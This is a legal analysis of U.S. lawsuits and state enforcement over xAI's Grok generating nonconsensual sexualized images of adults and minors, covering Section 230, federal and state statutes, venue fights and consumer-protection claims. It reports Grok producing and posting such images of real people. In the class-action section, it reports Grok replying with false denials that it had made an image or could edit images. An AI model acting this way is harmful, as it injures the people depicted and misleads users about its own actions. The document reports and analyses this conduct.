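Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for content their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Collin Walke, an Oklahoma privacy lawyer quoted in Fortune (2025), thought Hawley acted because he expected courts to extend Section 230 "as far as possible." *Bouck* suggests this expectation was too pessimistic, at least for generated content.

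In December 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin proposed repealing all of Section 230 after a two-year delay. That would also remove the protection for hosting users' posts, a much larger change than is needed to address the Grok images. Congress does not seem to have passed either measure as of December 6, 2026. Neither would make xAI liable by itself, because plaintiffs would still need a law that the company had broken. Section 230 could still block claims under a new federal right to sue, such as the one in the DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026.

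### The ruling that would settle the question

An appeals court would have to decide whether a picture that a company's model generates at a user's request is information provided by "another" person. The question would be clearest in a case about a private photo edit with a short prompt, because that would separate xAI's part in making the picture from X Corp.'s part in hosting it. The Ninth Circuit could decide the question for California and the other western states, and the Fifth Circuit could decide it for Texas, but only the Supreme Court could settle it nationally.

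Such a ruling may take years, partly because the Ninth Circuit held on August 10, 2026, in litigation against social media companies, that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick objects in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the law's main value lay in ending weak cases early. If a trial judge in one of the California Grok suits rejects the defense, xAI will usually have to keep defending the case and can't appeal immediately as of right. The question would reach the appeals court sooner if a judge accepted the defense and dismissed a whole suit, because the people in the pictures could then appeal immediately.

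## Lawsuits by the people depicted

Even if Section 230 does not protect xAI, the people in Grok's pictures need a law that gives them a right to sue. A claim that would easily succeed against the user who requested a picture may be hard to prove against xAI, which generated it. Four federal statutes offer possible claims, and all four let a successful plaintiff recover legal fees as well as damages.

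| Law | Who can sue | What xAI must have known | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masha's Law (18 U.S.C. 2255) | A person who was a victim of a listed crime while a minor | Whatever the listed crime requires | Actual losses or a fixed $150,000 |
| 18 U.S.C. 2252A(f) | Any person "aggrieved" by a crime under section 2252A or 1466A | Whatever that crime requires | Actual losses and punitive damages |
| Trafficking law (18 U.S.C. 1595) | A victim of trafficking | That it was profiting from a trafficking venture, or it should have known | Actual losses |
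| Intimate-image law of 2022 (15 U.S.C. 6851) | A person shown in an intimate picture | That the person had not consented, or it recklessly ignored the question | Actual losses or a fixed $150,000 |

### Masha's Law and section 2252A(f)

A plaintiff suing xAI under Masha's Law must show that the image is CSAM, that xAI committed one of the listed crimes by producing or distributing it, and that she suffered a personal injury as a result. She can sue even if no prosecutor has charged xAI, and she only has to prove the crime to the civil standard.

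Like a prosecutor, the plaintiff would find it difficult to prove what people at xAI knew. But if her case survives a motion to dismiss, she can demand xAI's internal records, including those showing what its classifiers flagged and who saw the results. Suing xAI as the user's accomplice would be harder, since some courts have held that Masha's Law does not allow such claims.

Victims who claim the fixed sum do not have to put a dollar value on their humiliation. In *Doe v. Boland*, the Sixth Circuit saw little point in making a child prove the amount of her losses once she had shown that she was the victim of such a crime. Courts have generally awarded the sum once per victim, not once per picture, so Jane Doe 4 would receive it only once if she won, even though her stepfather allegedly made more than 7,000 images. In a class action, xAI would owe $150 million for every thousand victims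 who won.

Masha's Law covers people who were victims "while a minor," so it seems to exclude a woman whose childhood photo someone altered after she turned 18, even though the resulting picture can be CSAM. Ashley St. Clair, who was 27 when she sued, alleges that users had Grok undress her in photos taken when she was 14, according to KEYT. Section 2252A(f) would suit her better because it has no such age limit, but she would have to persuade a jury to set the amount of damages.

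### The trafficking claim

The trafficking law requires less knowledge: a victim can sue a company that knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that it "knew or should have known" was engaged in trafficking. In *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), the Seventh Circuit let a victim sue Salesforce, which had sold business software to Backpage, a website notorious for advertising trafficked people. The three Tennessee teenagers who sued xAI in March also allege that it licensed Grok to other companies' apps. If xAI knowingly served an app whose main business was undressing people in images, that relationship would resemble the one in *Salesforce* more closely than xAI's dealings with any single user do.

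The harder problem is that altering a photo may not be trafficking. Sex trafficking of a child means, roughly, recruiting or obtaining a child for a commercial sex act, meaning one for which somebody gives money or anything else of value. The man who altered the teenagers' photos allegedly traded the results for explicit material of other minors, which is something of value, but the girls performed no sex act. A court could well dismiss this claim and still allow the one under Masha's Law.

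### Whether the 2022 intimate-image law covers fakes

The federal intimate-image law looks promising for an adult whom Grok depicted naked. It covers anyone who "discloses" an intimate picture, which is a broader term than "publish" in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and recklessness about consent is enough. By the first week of January 2026, xAI almost certainly knew that many people in the pictures had not consented to them.

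Congress wrote the 2022 law with real pictures in mind, however, and did not mention fakes. xAI could argue that the law requires the uncovered body parts "of an identifiable individual," and that a body generated by Grok is not any individual's body. The plaintiff could answer that Congress borrowed the same definition in 2025 for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, where a digital forgery is one kind of "intimate visual depiction," which suggests that the term can include fakes. But senators have since voted to add forgeries to the 2022 law, which would be unnecessary if it already covered them. The plaintiff seems to have the better argument on the text, since a bill that has not become law is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant.

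The law also exempts commercial pornography, unless someone produced it by force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. A man who sells pictures of himself on the subscription site OnlyFans sued X Corp. after someone posted his photos on X. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the suit in February 2026. He held that nobody had "produced" the pictures by fraud or misrepresentation, according to Law360's *Doe v. X Corp. et al*. The photos were real, so the ruling leaves the question about fakes open.

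These federal laws offer little help to an adult whom Grok depicted in an ordinary bikini, so the adults' suits rely mostly on state law.

### Product defects and other state claims

A plaintiff who claims that Grok is a defective product has to prove that it is a product, that its design was unreasonably dangerous, and that the design caused her injury. She does not have to prove what anyone at xAI knew about a particular picture. Most states let bystanders sue over defective products, so she need not have used Grok herself.

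xAI could argue that a chatbot is a service, not a product, but the trial judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* rejected the categorical version of that argument, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that courts have not adopted a general rule on when an AI system is defective.

In New York, a jury weighs the product's usefulness against its risks, as Baldocchi explains. California's rule is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. xAI could say that stricter filters would also block harmless edits, such as people's edits of their own photos. The plaintiffs could point out, as evidence that a safer design was possible, that rival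 chatbots refused the requests that Grok accepted in the Reuters test.

The type of injury may be the bigger obstacle. Product liability law developed to compensate people for bodily harm and damaged property, and many courts are reluctant to award damages for distress alone. An altered photo can cause severe distress without injuring anyone physically or damaging property. xAI would also blame the user, but a misuse that the manufacturer can foresee normally doesn't relieve it of liability.

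Some related theories fit Grok less well. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, but the plaintiffs say Grok worked as xAI designed it. A failure to warn is hard to connect to the injury because the warning would have gone to the user, who already knew what he was asking for. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, and a private plaintiff must usually show that she suffered a different kind of harm from the general public. A woman shown in one of the images has a decent argument that she did.

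A negligence claim requires proof that xAI owed the plaintiff a duty of care and breached it. Claims over the use of a person's likeness usually require a commercial use, so the plaintiffs stress that xAI restricted image generation to paying customers. Defamation requires the image to convey a false statement of fact. It would do so to someone who took it for a real photo, but probably not to someone who had read the request above it.

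Punitive damages normally require malice or a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Fortune (2026) that Musk "mocked people who were concerned" and did not seek a remedy for almost two weeks. A jury could treat posts mocking those people as evidence of the company's attitude, since Musk ran it.

### Ashley St. Clair's suit

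Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political commentator, sued xAI in a New York state court on January 15, 2026, and the company moved the case to federal court. She alleges that Grok altered real photos of her, some from her childhood, to show her naked or in sexual situations, and that the images circulated on X. She says she asked publicly and privately for them to be removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

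According to her complaint, Grok generated a promise to stop, and the defendants then "retaliated" by cutting off her X account's income and generating many more images. Her messages are more useful to her than the promise because they document her refusal.

MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists claims including defective design, manufacturing and marketing; negligence; and unjust enrichment. The plaintiff's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, told Newsday that xAI is "a public nuisance and a not reasonably safe product."

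xAI answered the same day by suing St. Clair in Texas over her choice of court. KEYT gives the amount as $75,000. That may say little about xAI's actual losses, because federal courts can hear a state-law dispute between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. Goldberg said she had never seen a defendant make such a move.

Days later, the New York federal judge refused St. Clair an emergency order against further images but told xAI to explain why a longer-lasting injunction should not follow. Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026) adds that the judge asked why the case should not go to Texas. On June 23 the court enforced xAI's Texas clause. St. Clair then asked the Second Circuit for a writ of mandamus, a rarely granted order that would make the judge reverse the decision. Mealey's reports that in July the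 judge refused to pause the transfer in the meantime, finding that St. Clair was unlikely to succeed.

The press does not seem to have reported the Second Circuit's decision as of December 6, 2026. In August, xAI asked the Texas court to let its own suit against her continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Almost a year after she sued, the reported rulings have addressed procedure, not whether Grok is defective.

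### The adults' class action

A South Carolina woman filed the January 23 class action as Jane Doe. She had posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X on January 2 and found the next day that Grok had posted a version of it showing her in a revealing bikini. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, reports from the complaint that the picture stayed up for three days, that more than a hundred people viewed it, and that it had no label saying AI had made it. She says X refused to take it down and Grok generated replies denying that it had made the picture or could edit images.

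The *Class Action Complaint* in her case names two xAI companies but not X Corp. It contains eleven claims, including design and manufacturing defects, negligence, public nuisance, defamation, and unauthorized use of her likeness. She wants to represent everyone in the country whom Grok showed in a sexualized image without their consent. xAI replied to Bloomberg Government with an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies."

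By July there were four plaintiffs. A woman from Ohio says Grok posted at least six altered images of her in two days, and a man from New Jersey says it posted two based on a shirtless photo of him. The fourth is the woman whose father allegedly altered her childhood pictures. The differences between their cases could make it harder to get the class certified, because common questions must outweigh individual ones. Whether xAI left out standard safeguards is a common question, but how explicit each picture was, who saw it and how it affected the person are individual questions, and the answers may also depend on different states' laws.

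In May, xAI asked the court to require the plaintiffs to use their real names, arguing that they had not shown a need for secrecy, according to Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al*. Parties in American courts normally have to give their names, but judges can make exceptions after weighing the danger to the plaintiffs against the public's interest and any unfairness to the defendant. On July 30, Judge P. Casey Pitts found the plaintiffs' fears of harm and retaliation reasonable and let them keep their pseudonyms (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). The ruling matters beyond this case because many victims would not sue over a fake picture if doing so permanently linked their names to it.

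In the latest reported ruling, on September 28, Pitts refused to move the case to Texas or pause it. xAI could argue for a pause after the father's arrest because federal law requires one in some civil suits over injuries to a child while a criminal case about the same events is pending.

### The suits over images of children

The three Tennessee teenagers' case is the main test of Masha's Law against xAI. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says a man took some of their photographs from social media and persuaded one girl to send him others. He allegedly used an app that relied on Grok to turn them into explicit pictures and videos, which he traded on Discord, Telegram and the file-sharing service Mega. NCMEC has added the files to its database, so the girls will be notified whenever the images appear in a criminal case. One has recurring nightmares, and another cannot sleep without medical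 help.

The plaintiffs are suing under Masha's Law, the trafficking law and California law, and they want an injunction as well as damages. They have to link the man's app to xAI's servers and prove what people at xAI knew.

The proposed class covers everyone in the United States whose real childhood images Grok turned into "sexualized" ones. Lieff Cabraser estimates that it has thousands of members. The class includes people whom Masha's Law does not cover, because a sexualized picture of a clothed child is often not CSAM. Finding the members would be difficult, since a child whose photo a stranger altered in a private app may never learn of it, and xAI's records may be the only way to identify her. As of December 6, 2026, the press does not seem to have reported xAI's formal answer to the complaint or any ruling on these claims.

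In August, a woman whom Law360 describes as a survivor filed another proposed class action in a California federal court. She alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok make CSAM and then uses the output to train Grok to make more. The training allegation could help her prove knowledge, because people at a company decide what goes into its training data, whereas Grok generates a picture in seconds with nobody watching. If she could show that xAI's staff saw CSAM among the outputs and kept it for training, she would have evidence of knowing possession. If an automated system collected the outputs without anyone looking, she would be back to arguing about general awareness. The press does not seem to have reported a ruling in her case either.

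### Amani Al-Khatahtbeh's suit

The newest reported suit dates from November 18, 2026. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of MuslimGirl.com, had posted a photo of herself on X in a fur coat and hijab. She alleges that several users asked Grok for sexual versions and that it posted pictures of her in bikinis and lingerie, including one without her hijab. She says that when she reported the images, X hid them from her but not from other users, and that some were still public in March. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarizes her complaint.

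Her main claim is under a California law on digitally made sexual images, Civil Code section 1708.86. It allows damages of between $1,500 and $50,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. But the law covers nudity and sexual conduct, which the bikini and lingerie pictures may not show. It also does not obviously cover the harm of removing a hijab, which she says deliberately targeted her religion. Her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress may suit that harm better, because it depends on how outrageous the conduct was, not on which body parts a picture shows.

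She disputes that the user made the images, arguing that a prompt "is a request for material; it is not the material itself." She also wants the court to order xAI and X Corp. to screen prompts and outputs, refuse requests to undress identifiable people, and remove reported images within 72 hours. Such an order would do more for future victims than the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty, because it would cover the making of new images.

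### Whether the plaintiffs have to sue in Texas

Many of these disputes have stalled over which court should hear them. X's terms of service required users to sue in California until November 2024, when X changed the location to Texas. A Texas clause made sense because X had just moved its headquarters to Bastrop, near Austin, but Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) found the choice of courts within Texas surprising. KQED notes that the clause points to the state's northern federal district, which does not include Bastrop. Santa Clara law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that this is "a form of judge shopping." One of the district's judges, O'Connor, reported Tesla stock in his financial disclosure for 2023. Since April 2026, xAI's own terms have sent disputes to the northern district or to state courts in two Texas counties.

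Where a case is heard could change the result as well as the cost. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), the Supreme Court held that when a judge transfers a case under a forum-selection clause, the new court uses its own state's rules to decide which state's law applies. A court in Texas might therefore apply Texas law. In *Boyles v. Kerr* (1993), a man had secretly filmed himself having sex with a woman and shown the tape to friends. The Texas Supreme Court threw out her award because Texas does not recognize a general claim for negligently causing emotional distress. A Grok plaintiff whose only injury is distress would want to avoid that precedent.

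A forum-selection clause binds only people who agreed to it, so someone who has used neither X nor Grok should be able to sue in another court. The woman whose father allegedly altered her pictures, for example, does not appear to be an X user. Al-Khatahtbeh says she never accepted xAI's terms, but she posted her photo on X, so X Corp. may still rely on its own terms.

In the adults' class action, xAI argued that the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshots of the sign-up screens and that some of the changes came after the suit began. They also noted that the man from New Jersey joined in 2009, under terms that did not bind him to later versions. Judge Pitts kept the case in California.

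Another San José judge, Beth Labson Freeman, had ruled against xAI in August in *Skaggs v. X.AI*, the privacy case about Grok's sign-up and chat screens. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes the notice of Grok's terms on the sign-up page as gray text at the bottom, below four sign-up buttons and a line for people who already had accounts. The judge thought a new user would stop reading at that line. In *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, Goldman thinks the flaws were easy to avoid, which also means xAI can easily fix them for future users.

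The chat screen's notice says, "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms." Taken literally, that would bind a woman who messages Grok only to ask it to remove a picture of her. That would be harsh, since she would lose her choice of court by trying to limit the damage. Under the reasoning in *Skaggs*, her message would create a contract only if she had actually seen the terms or the notice was conspicuous. The press does not seem to have reported a ruling that a removal request alone was enough to form a contract. St. Clair lost because she had conceded that she saw the terms.

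X and xAI have won several other transfers. In *Doe v. X Corp.* (November 2025), the judge relied on a banner that X had displayed for a month and on press coverage of the new terms. That case seems to be the OnlyFans creator's suit, which O'Connor dismissed less than four months later. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* (2026), a California judge followed the transfer ruling in *Doe* after the plaintiff failed to oppose the transfer.

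### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would settle whether victims of fakes have a federal claim by expanding the 2022 intimate-image law. A person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it in order to share it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* summarizes the other terms. The defendant must have known that the person did not consent, or recklessly ignored the question, and labeling the picture as fake would be no defense. The victim could choose damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the picture is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, or could instead prove her actual losses and the defendant's profits. She would have ten years to sue and could ask to use a pseudonym.

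Adults would gain the most from the bill, because children can already sue under Masha's Law. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill would cover a user who requests a fake nude in the private app and never posts it. In a suit against xAI, the recklessness standard would help the plaintiff on the question of consent, but the plaintiff would still have to show that the company "knowingly" made a picture that its software generated automatically. The bill covers only sexually explicit fakes, so it would probably not help the many women whom Grok showed in ordinary bikinis. It also might not apply to the pictures of January 2026, because courts presume that a new law creating liability does not cover past conduct unless Congress says so.

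The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously on January 13, 2026, while the Grok pictures were in the news. The House has not voted on it. Paris Hilton, who has campaigned for the bill, returned to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. In *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, the digital rights group Fight for the Future blames the delay on Speaker Mike Johnson, who has not brought the bill to the floor. The group supports the bill because it considers it specific and no threat to lawful speech. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty, has also endorsed the bill. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it and win another Senate vote.

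## State deepfake laws and the attorneys general's cases

Nearly every state now has a law on sexual deepfakes. Most of these laws punish the person who makes or shares an image. Many states have also extended their criminal CSAM laws to generated images, and a few have passed laws against companies that supply the tools to make them. The table gives examples of each.

| Law | What it covers | Knowledge or intent | Main penalty |
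|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Code 18.2-386.2 | Sharing or selling a nude or partly nude image of a recognizable person | Malice, and an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | Up to 12 months in jail and a $2,500 fine |
| California AB 1831 and SB 1381 | AI-generated or altered sexual images of minors | Knowing that the image shows a minor in sexual conduct | County jail or state prison, up to six years for commercial distribution |
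| California AB 621 | Making and disclosing a sexual deepfake, or helping someone do so | Should have known there was no consent; for helpers, knowledge or recklessness | Up to $250,000 to the victim, or $50,000 per violation to the state |
| Texas HB 149 | Developing or distributing AI to make CSAM or illegal deepfakes | That must be the "sole intent" | Up to $200,000 per violation |
| Tennessee's 2025 law | Possessing, distributing or producing technology designed to make CSAM | Knowingly | Felony prison terms, longest for producing it |

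### Laws against making or sharing an image

Virginia's statute is a typical law of the first kind. It covers an image "created by any means whatsoever" that shows an actual, recognizable person nude or with the genitals, pubic area, buttocks or female breast exposed. This list of body parts is broader than the TAKE IT DOWN Act's, and a picture of a woman in a thong could qualify.

The intent requirement makes the law much narrower in practice. A user who posts a fake nude of a former girlfriend to frighten her commits the crime, but one who tags @Grok under a stranger's photo as a joke or for his own gratification could say he did not intend to coerce, harass or intimidate her. Someone who makes a picture and keeps it has not shared or sold it.

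xAI is further from this offense than the user, since prosecutors would have to find a person at the company who acted with malice toward somebody in a picture. The statute also exempts online services for "content provided by another person." That wording resembles Section 230's, so a Virginia prosecutor would face the same argument over who provided a Grok image.

California's equivalent crime, added in 2024, fits these images better. It applies to anyone who intentionally creates and distributes a realistic sexual image of an identifiable person, if they know or should know that this will cause serious emotional distress and it does. The definition includes intimate body parts "clearly visible through clothing," so it covers images of people in transparent clothing, which the federal act leaves unclear. A first offense normally carries up to six months in jail.

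A prosecutor could argue that xAI both created and distributed the pictures in @Grok's public replies, and that by early January the company should have known how much distress they caused. Proving that xAI acted "intentionally" would be harder, because software made each picture without an employee choosing to. The image must also be one that a reasonable person would believe is real. xAI has made a related argument in Britain, where the lawmaker Jess Asato is suing over sexualized images of her. According to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk’s SpaceX Over Grok AI’s Creation of Child Sexual* (2026), the company says obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's privacy.

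Other states use similar categories. According to their attorneys general, Washington bans disclosing fabricated intimate images without consent, and Michigan makes it a crime to spread pornographic deepfakes and creates a right to sue over it. None of these laws clearly covers an ordinary bikini picture of an adult.

### CSAM laws extended to generated images

In *People v. Gerber* (2011), a California appeals court reversed the conviction of a father who had put his 13-year-old daughter's head on pornographic pictures. He had been convicted of possessing the images, but the court held that the state's CSAM statute required a real child to have engaged in or simulated the sexual conduct. California's statute therefore did not cover such morphed images, although federal law already did.

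AB 1831 and SB 1381, two overlapping bills that took effect in January 2025, closed the gap by extending the state's CSAM offenses to digitally altered and AI-generated material. If Gerber made the same pictures with Grok today, he could not rely on the argument that won his appeal.

California law defines "sexual conduct" to include intercourse, other listed acts, and exhibiting the genitals, pubic area or rectal area "for the purpose of sexual stimulation of the viewer." Exhibition does not require nudity, and in *People v. Kongs* (1994) a California court applied the definition to photographs of clothed girls that focused on the genital area. Because purpose is part of the definition, a user's written request could matter more than it does under the federal statute. A plain full-length picture of a child in a swimsuit would still be difficult to prosecute, since the picture itself has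 to exhibit one of those areas.

Possessing such material is a crime only if the person knows that it shows a minor in sexual conduct. Possession is punishable by up to a year in county jail or a longer term in state prison, and commercial distribution can bring six years. When the material depicts wholly invented children, California faces the same First Amendment limits as Congress under *Free Speech Coalition* and, if its courts follow the Seventh Circuit, *Anderegg*.

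These offenses do not exempt general-purpose models. xAI generates, delivers and stores the pictures, and some of its customers pay. But prosecutors would still have difficulty proving that xAI had the required knowledge, as they would under federal law. In practice, the two bills help them mainly against users.

### Laws against supplying the tool

AB 621, which took effect on January 1, 2026, comes closest to fitting Grok. It strengthened Civil Code section 1708.86, under which Amani Al-Khatahtbeh is suing. A person shown in a digitally made sexual image can sue anyone who created and intentionally disclosed it and who knew, or reasonably should have known, that she had not consented. She can also sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps. Public prosecutors can now bring cases too and seek up to $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

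The law also targets businesses that keep nudification services running, such as web hosts and payment companies. If such a business receives evidence that it is serving a "deepfake pornography service" and does not stop within 30 days, the law presumes that it is liable. The term covers services whose main purpose is making these images, which excludes Grok because people use it for many other things. But xAI sells access to its models, and the Tennessee teenagers allege that a nudification app ran on Grok. If prosecutors sent xAI evidence that one of its customers was such an app, xAI would have 30 days to stop supplying it before being presumed liable.

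Under the ordinary rule, xAI would be liable for its own images if it "created and intentionally disclosed" them. A court might find "reasonably should have known" easier to apply to a company than a criminal statute's "knowingly." By January 2026, anyone running Grok should have known that strangers were requesting pictures of women who had not agreed. But the law covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so it leaves out most of what @Grok posted. The new provisions also took effect four days too late to cover the December 28 picture of two girls.

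Texas and Tennessee wrote much narrower laws. The Texas act, HB 149, which also took effect on January 1, 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or illegal deepfakes. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot plainly has other intentions. The act also gives developers a defense when another person uses their system in a prohibited way, which is almost exactly xAI's position on the January images. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and he must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation.

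Tennessee makes it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce technology, including AI, that is "specifically designed" to make CSAM. Possessing such technology carries one to six years in prison, distributing it three to 15, and producing it eight to 30. The law would apply to someone who retrained an open model on abuse images and distributed it. Prosecutors could not easily apply it to Grok, whose published rules forbid sexualizing children, unless they had evidence that xAI designed the product to make CSAM.

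Both states had a sensible reason to draft their laws this way. Any capable image model can produce CSAM if its safeguards fail, so a ban on tools that *can* make it would cover all of them. But the better a product's lawful uses, the safer its developer is from these laws, even if the product's safeguards are weak. Minnesota chose a broader rule for nudification tools, and xAI is challenging it in court.

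### From California's investigation to the state suits

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of xAI on January 14, 2026, calling Grok's role in the images "shocking" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)). Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images, and gave it five days to report on what it was doing.

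Such a letter creates a record that the company was notified and warns of a lawsuit, but it cannot compel the company to do anything. Bonta could sue under AB 621 or under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. To prove a practice unlawful, he would have to show that xAI broke some other law, but he would not need to show that for an unfair or fraudulent one. California had not sued by November 23, when Virginia and Oregon became the first states to do so.

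On January 23, the bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI over Grok’s Creation of Nonconsensual*, 2026). According to the D.C. Attorney General's office, they asked the company to stop making the images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let every X user decide whether Grok may edit their posts. The last demand is the most practical because it would protect a woman in an ordinary bikini picture without anybody having to decide whether the picture was illegal. It would not protect people whose photos a user uploads from elsewhere.

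The attorneys general also acknowledged some progress. The North Carolina Department of Justice said that xAI's measures from the previous week "appear to have reduced the number of sexualized images," a statement xAI will probably quote in court.

Baltimore sued before any state did, filing *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026) in the local circuit court on March 24 under the city's own consumer protection ordinance. By May 28 the case had moved to federal court, according to *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The press does not seem to have reported any decision since then on whether the case will stay there or whether the claims are valid.

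Oregon and Virginia may find it easier than a city would to keep their cases in state court, because federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states and a state, unlike a city, doesn't count as a citizen. In September 2026, a federal judge also sent Florida's consumer protection suit against OpenAI back to state court (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). xAI could still look for a federal issue in the two states' complaints.

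Before Virginia sued, SpaceX told investors in an October securities filing that the state was considering legal action, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Virginia and Oregon coordinated their filings and hired the same outside law firm, which a former New Jersey attorney general founded. Oregon sued X Corp., two xAI companies and SpaceX, so the state may not have to establish at the outset which company made which promise.

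### How the consumer-protection theory works

Every state has a law against deceiving consumers, and most of these laws are decades old. The state has to show that a business told consumers something false, or left out something important, in connection with goods or services it supplies. In such a case, the pictures are evidence that the statement was false. The state doesn't have to prove that any one of them is CSAM or a digital forgery, identify who is in it, or show which employee knew about it.

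The Consumer Federation of America (2026) had already argued in January that xAI was breaking laws on unfair and deceptive practices as well as laws on CSAM and intimate images. The three suits rely on three groups of statements.

In its rules, X declares "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and forbids intimate pictures that their subjects did not agree to. Baltimore adds that Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, told a Senate committee in January 2024 that the child exploitation policy could cover computer-generated images. xAI's acceptable use policy has banned pornographic depictions of real people since January 2025. The city argues that the companies were breaking these rules themselves, because Grok made and posted the pictures.

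On January 14, X said it had stopped the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Virginia calls X's January statements "false, deceptive or misleading," partly because users could still make such pictures in the separate app and on the website, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers, Oregon and Virginia* (2026). Virginia also alleges that users openly shared ways around the limits and that the companies were slow to close them.

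According to Silverman, Oregon alleges that the companies failed to disclose risks they knew about. Baltimore alleges more specifically that nobody told residents that Grok tended to sexualize real people with little prompting, or that any photo they posted might become material for it.

The January 14 announcement is especially useful to the states because it concerned revealing clothing. Almost no deepfake law covers a bikini picture of an adult, but if @Grok posted one in February, it would directly contradict what X had told the public. For example, if an investigator had asked @Grok that month to put a consenting colleague in a bikini and it had complied, the picture would show that the safeguard did not work as X had described, even though nobody was wronged.

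Baltimore's ordinance also goes further than a fraud claim by covering statements with the "capacity, tendency, or effect" of misleading. A practice can violate it "whether or not any consumer in fact has been misled," so the city does not have to produce a resident who read X's rules and believed them.

All three suits also make a claim that does not depend on a false statement. Baltimore alleges unfair practices, meaning that Grok injures people who cannot reasonably avoid it, since it can make a picture of someone who has never used it. Oregon calls the companies' conduct "unconscionable." Virginia's closest claim is that weak safeguards were a deliberate feature, though its case seems to depend mainly on misrepresentation. These claims allow the plaintiffs to put the product's design before a judge: the missing filters, "Spicy" mode and the decision to reserve image generation for paying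 customers.

The remedies also make these claims attractive. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each willful violation. Oregon's statute allows up to $25,000 for each willful violation, but the state has said only that its claim exceeds $1 million and that it will name a penalty at trial. Both states also want the courts to bar further violations and make the companies give up their profits from the conduct. Baltimore asks for changes to the platform's design and marketing, which could protect people in the future whom damages would not reach.

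Consumer law may also help plaintiffs get past Section 230. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), an anonymous messaging app had promised to unmask and ban users who bullied others, and allegedly never did. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block claims that the app broke this promise, but did block claims that its design was defective. Baltimore seems to have written its complaint with this distinction in mind, since it says its claims arise from the defendants' "own deceptive and unfair commercial conduct." The city also describes Grok as the creator of the images, in case a court rejects that argument.

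New Mexico recently won a large case on this theory. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms and had engaged in unconscionable practices, and it set the penalty at $375 million. The Ninth Circuit's August decision in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) also makes it harder for companies to use an early appeal to halt such suits in that circuit's federal courts. The decision does not bind Oregon's or Virginia's state courts.

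### xAI's reply and the weak points

The company's November 23 statement did not address the lawsuits directly, but it described classifiers that check every prompt and output, which partly answers the Oregon attorney general's charge that the safeguards were "non-existent." This description is also a new public claim about safety, which the states could add to the complaint if it is false. If it is true, they will ask why so many pictures got through. As of December 6, 2026, xAI does not seem to have filed a formal answer in either case.

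Its best argument is probably that X's rules restrict what users may do rather than make promises. A reader could take "zero tolerance" as a description of what happens to offenders, or as a general boast that nobody relies on. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), the Ninth Circuit rejected a false advertising claim over YouTube's professed commitment to free expression, because such statements are opinion. "Zero tolerance" is more definite than that, but less definite than the January 14 announcement, which described a technical measure that either worked or did not.

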